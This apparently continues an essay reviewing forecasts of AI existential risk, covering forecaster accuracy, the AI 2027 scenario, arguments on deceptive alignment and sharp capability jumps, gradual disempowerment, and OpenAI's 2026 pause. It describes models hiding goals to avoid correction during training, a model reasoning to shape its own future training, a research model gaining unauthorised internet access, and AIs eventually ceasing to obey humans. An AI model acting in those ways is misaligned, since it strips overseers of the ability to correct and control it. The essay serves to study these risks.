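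The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across that result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple algorithm that extended existing trends.

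The data give little support for the idea that superforecasters underestimated the danger because they underestimated the technology. People who were more accurate on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Superforecasters also gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, so doubt about its arrival doesn't fully explain their low estimates. Their mistakes about benchmarks don't show whether they are right about what AGIs would do.

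### The record of "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much closer to what Mowshowitz asks forecasters to do. It describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best score was 74.5%. They had also expected the leading company to reach annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

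This record was good compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimated that progress had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. He ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

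Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then found, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that their scenario had also been too cautious about how much AI would speed up AI progress. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

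Assigning a probability below 4% to an outcome that happened is an error similar in size to the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad. Working through the steps in detail did not prevent this error. The scenario's success is not a clear win for the inside view either, because forecasts of this kind rely heavily on extending trend lines, which is closer to the outside view.

Its record is also weaker on human behaviour. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that *AI 2027* had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly described the move from text predictors to chatbots and then agents, but wrongly expected the internet to split into ideological blocs. This is a serious limitation for Mowshowitz's approach, because many of his questions concern how people will respond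 to AGI.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems are now among the best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that by November they matched or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election.

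The contest's second question is conditional. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already failing, its victories will predict bad years it did not cause. Similarly, AGI might be more likely to arrive in worlds where governments are careless, and some of the danger in those worlds would come from the carelessness. Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. Earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

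The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. Nobody can do this with the arrival of AGI. Every scored forecast so far comes from a world in which humans were still in control, and none tests what happens when that is in doubt. Even the outcome would be weak evidence of who had judged the odds well. If AGI arrived and humanity kept control, this would favour a forecaster who had put the risk at 5% over one who had put it at 50% by less than two to one.

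## Have optimists said what happens, and what do events since 2023 show?

In April 2023, nearly six weeks before Mowshowitz posted his essay, Colbourn (2023) used the Effective Altruism Forum to ask people who thought AGI would probably turn out well to explain how. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn wrote that there were plenty of stories about doom and asked, "Where are the similar stories illustrating how things go right?"

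In some of the replies, optimists do seem to avoid the question of what happens. One commenter argued that most specific hypotheses are wrong and that doom requires several of them to be right at once. They also wrote that AGI would be closer to a very intelligent human than to a "naive optimiser", a machine that pursues its goal regardless of anything else. When Colbourn asked why, the commenter replied that humans are the only general intelligences we know, but granted that this was uncertain. This case rests mostly on a low prior for doom and gives little idea of what the AGI would do.

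Another commenter, David Johnston, did name some steps. He was at least 99% sure that people would keep making a commonsense investment in controlling AI. He thought it 65% likely that no sudden change in AI would make that investment inadequate, and 70% likely that human politics would then produce an acceptable result. The product is 45%, and he added something for worlds where control is harder but people try harder. Johnston warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, but his steps were specific enough to dispute. Colbourn argued that control could fail without a sudden change, because users could already get GPT-4 to ignore its rules. Johnston replied that GPT-4 was still easier to control than older and weaker chatbots.

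The most detailed optimistic arguments of that spring came from two of the contest's prize-winners, and each concerns a single mechanism.

### Would training produce a deceptive AI?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of training and the source of most existential risk from AI. Wheaton argued nearly the opposite in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

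Wheaton begins with what a deceptive system would need. It must have goals about the outside world, and these must extend beyond the current training episode, or it would have no reason to wait. It must understand what its developers want, or it could not pretend to want the same thing. It must also know that it is a model in training and that its behaviour affects how training changes it.

His argument depends on the order in which these properties develop. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then use human feedback to adjust its behaviour (fine-tuning). Wheaton thinks pre-training teaches a model what it means to follow directions and behave ethically, but gives it no long-term goals. When fine-tuning starts, the model already understands roughly what its developers want, so fine-tuning only has to make that its goal.

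Suppose that during fine-tuning a model begins to develop a slightly wrong goal, pleasing the user. This goal usually produces the same answers as the one its developers intended, but not when a user wants to hear that a bad business plan is good. If the goal covers only the present conversation, the model flatters the user and gets a low score, and training moves it towards the intended goal. To avoid this correction, the model would have to give the honest answer strategically so that it could flatter people later, which it can't do before it has long-term goals. Wheaton points out that any model hiding a wrong goal must encounter such cases in training, because otherwise its goal and the intended one would never conflict.

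He also argues that long-term goals are unlikely to develop by accident. Training makes small changes that improve performance on the current batch of examples. A slightly longer-term goal would immediately reduce the model's performance somewhat, and would still be too short-term to make deception worthwhile.

This does answer "what happens?", but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 1%. Wheaton offers no calculation, and several times he rejects an alternative because he finds it hard to imagine. He also expects developers to deliberately train models to have long-term goals, and relies on them doing so after the model has acquired the right goal. If there were a 10% chance that some developer got the order wrong, and a 20% chance that deception followed, that alone would make the risk 2%.

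If the people who score a model's answers like flattery, training will reward it, and the model can become manipulative without any hidden plan. Wheaton calls such systems "direct reward optimizers" and excludes them from his estimate, although he considers them a much more plausible source of risk than deceptive alignment. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about deception and still be quite worried about AI.

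In 2023 the only internally misaligned machine learning models Wheaton had seen were toy cases that researchers had built to be misaligned. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that GLM-5.3, a more ordinary model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. Its reasoning therefore shows some knowledge of its situation and sometimes extends beyond the current episode, which Wheaton thought would be hard to produce by accident. But the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, which fits his view that models learn what developers want before they can deceive them.

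Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a model might protect its aims. But it doesn't show how likely a model is to acquire aims its developers would reject, because the evidence is from one model that occasionally reasoned this way to protect goals it thought its developers held.

### Does human evolution predict a sudden jump?

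Some people expect AI to go through a "sharp left turn", a sudden and general increase in capability that causes alignment methods to fail. They often compare AI training to human evolution. Evolution took millions of years to produce the human brain, and then humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time. Humans also stopped doing what evolution had selected them for, since many people who could have more children choose not to.

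In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the human jump to culture. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans found a way to pass on part of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learned outlived them, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

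AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model. They don't train a model for billions of steps, delete what it learned, and then make one small change to the design, so they have no similar store of wasted learning to draw on. Pope concludes that evolution should not influence forecasts of AI progress.

Pope does what Mowshowitz's title recommends. He works out what happened in human evolution and asks whether the same thing would happen with AI, rather than accepting evolution as a reference class because it looks similar. His history is slightly oversimplified, since some other animals also pass on skills, as when young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders. A commenter also pointed out that human capabilities jumped again after people invented farming, long after they had culture, and that Pope's explanation doesn't cover this.

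Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that we would find it reassuring about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, so what actually happened must be at least slightly worrying. He is right that this counts as evidence, but it may be very weak evidence if Pope's explanation is right.

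The more important disagreement is about the future. Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly if it contributed to AI research or gathered its own training data, but he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave time for experiments. Mowshowitz asks what happens when AI can do the work of a human researcher, but faster and in many copies. He expects a few years of acceleration and then some months in which humans are mostly not involved, which he writes "seems like a sharp enough left turn to me."

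AI has since begun to speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues estimated that it had done so at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is far below the orders of magnitude Mowshowitz had in mind and compatible with Pope's more gradual picture. However, the speedup came sooner than forecasters expected, which leaves less time for the experiments Pope was counting on, even if progress is gradual.

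Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the 88 combinations would cause catastrophic interference, though he wants researchers to check. Mowshowitz replies that all of these advances involved systems of similar ability, while the predicted failures come at much higher levels. Testing the combinations would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the methods work on much more capable systems, which might get around them in ways that weaker systems can't.

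### What happens after the last step?

Wheaton and Pope each argue that a particular route to disaster is unlikely, but neither describes a world full of AGIs. Matthew Barnett did in June 2023, in a reply to Colbourn that described the future he thought most likely in ten steps.

In Barnett's scenario, AI improves without sudden leaps, so researchers know roughly what it will soon be able to do. Governments pass far-reaching laws before it becomes dangerous enough to take over, and companies spend billions of dollars on safety to pass audits. Training usually produces systems that are friendly to humans, because being good is simpler than lying. Auditors miss some misalignment, but most of it is slight. Competition then pushes people to automate nearly every job, including management, which gives AIs "effective control of the world". Wages fall almost to zero, humans retire, and a large welfare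 state makes most people richer than they were in 2023. In the scenario's tenth step, the world continues to evolve with AIs in control.

A reader called aogara asked how long humans would survive after that, and whether any group of them could still change the direction of civilisation. Colbourn agreed that the scenario looked fragile, because even subtle misalignment might eventually destroy nearly everything of value.

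Months later, Colbourn found that Barnett had already described a possible continuation in May. In that account, too, humans retire and hand over power, keeping only their official titles. Most AIs are content to work for humans at first, but their values drift, and eventually they decide to stop obeying. The result is human disempowerment or extinction, perhaps within years or decades of the first AGI. This could happen even if nobody builds a deceptive system and alignment is nearly perfect at the start.

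Barnett's hopeful scenario and his tale of doom are therefore largely the same story, except that the hopeful one stops earlier. He put the probability of AIs suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone below 10%, but he gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment in general, especially over long periods. Someone who heard only the first estimate would think him much more optimistic than he was.

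*Stages of Survival* lists five possible results: the world permanently does without AGI, humans keep control and avoid catastrophe, humans keep control and cause a catastrophe, AGIs take control without catastrophe, or AGIs take control and cause one. Barnett's ten steps end with AGIs in control and no catastrophe so far. Whether this outcome is good depends on what keeps it stable.

Writers on AI now call this kind of slow loss "gradual disempowerment". A British monarch still has to approve every new law, but none has refused since 1708, and one who tried would have little power to stop the law. Humans could end up with the same kind of formal authority over AIs. Governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs did all the work and produced all the wealth, much of that need would disappear. The welfare payments in Barnett's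 scenario would then depend on laws that humans might no longer be able to enforce.

Barnett put the chance of the bad continuation below 50%, mainly because people could ask AI to foresee the problem and tell them how to prevent it. He said this could fail if there were no solution, or if only a superintelligence could find one, possibly too late. It could also fail if people ignored the advice or were unable to cooperate well enough to follow it.

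*The Crux List* asks whether AI systems could increasingly take control even before they are AGIs, and whether this is already happening. AI companies have handed AI systems enough research work to speed up progress, but we can't tell from the speed-up alone whether the companies could still take that work back, or whether they would accept the drawbacks of doing so.

### How many reasons are there to expect survival?

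In one prediction market, traders assumed that AGI turns out okay and bet on the reason. "Okay" meant achieving at least 20% of the best possible future's value. Traders disagreed widely, and at one point the leading explanation, at only 12%, was that AI would develop gradually enough for people to solve each serious alignment problem before the next one arrived. Another 10% went to early AI making civilisation saner and better at coordinating, and 8% to a simple method working, such as training a model on human writing and rewarding it for being nice.

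The spread could be encouraging, since having many ways to survive is safer than having one, but some of the explanations conflict. Traders gave 6% to a great effort that delays AI until people have solved alignment, and another 6% to alignment being easy enough for the leading group to solve without losing its lead. People who expect the first should want a slowdown, while people who expect the second may see little need for one. If both act on their expectations, they may hinder each other.

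The market also doesn't measure how likely an okay outcome is, because every trader had to assume there would be one. The disagreement doesn't prove that optimists are wrong, either. People could disagree just as much about which of several diseases would kill an elderly man while agreeing that he is unlikely to live another thirty years.

### Will institutions slow things down?

A more recent group of writers puts less weight on how AIs behave and more on how slowly organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that AI is like a separate species. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

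Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless people change how they test drugs. They want to reform institutions so that society benefits sooner, and to make society more resilient to the harms.

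They also doubt that AI can yet do research on its own. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading AI agents. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. AI could already be making research faster even so, since an assistant that can't write a good paper alone may still save a scientist months of programming.

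Kapoor and colleagues rely on a specific mechanism that has a good record with other technologies. But dangerous uses of AI may not have to pass through the same institutions as useful ones. A criminal can release a computer virus without the kind of regulatory approval a company needs to sell a new drug. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why they want more resilience and don't rely on alignment alone.

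Competition could also weaken the mechanism. An old bank might need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new bank could do without most of the departments that slow the old one down. If customers moved to the new bank, the change would happen as fast as they opened accounts there. Regulation could prevent this, as it often does in banking, so the argument again depends on what governments choose.

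Kapoor and colleagues give a better account of the next several years than of the more distant future. Slow institutions would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, but would not determine who is in control once the changes are complete. Barnett's scenario could still happen over forty years.

### Will developers stop when they see danger?

Many of these arguments assume that people will act when something goes wrong. Mowshowitz doubted that this was a safe assumption, and two cases involving OpenAI tested it in the autumn of 2026.

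On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause was substantive, since these measures address the failure that caused it.

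During the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The two decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a company from stopping. OpenAI gave up time and a planned product, and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

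But these cases were relatively easy because the company owned the models and could stop its own work without permission from a foreign government or millions of users. Nobody had to shut down an AGI that had copied itself across the internet, or that hospitals and power companies already depended on. The pause also lasted only eleven days, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety required a year-long pause while competitors continued.

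Those competitors continued. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The delay worked as intended if GPT-6.2 Astra met the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, but it achieved much less if OpenAI had become more willing to accept problems because it was falling behind. The release dates fit either explanation.
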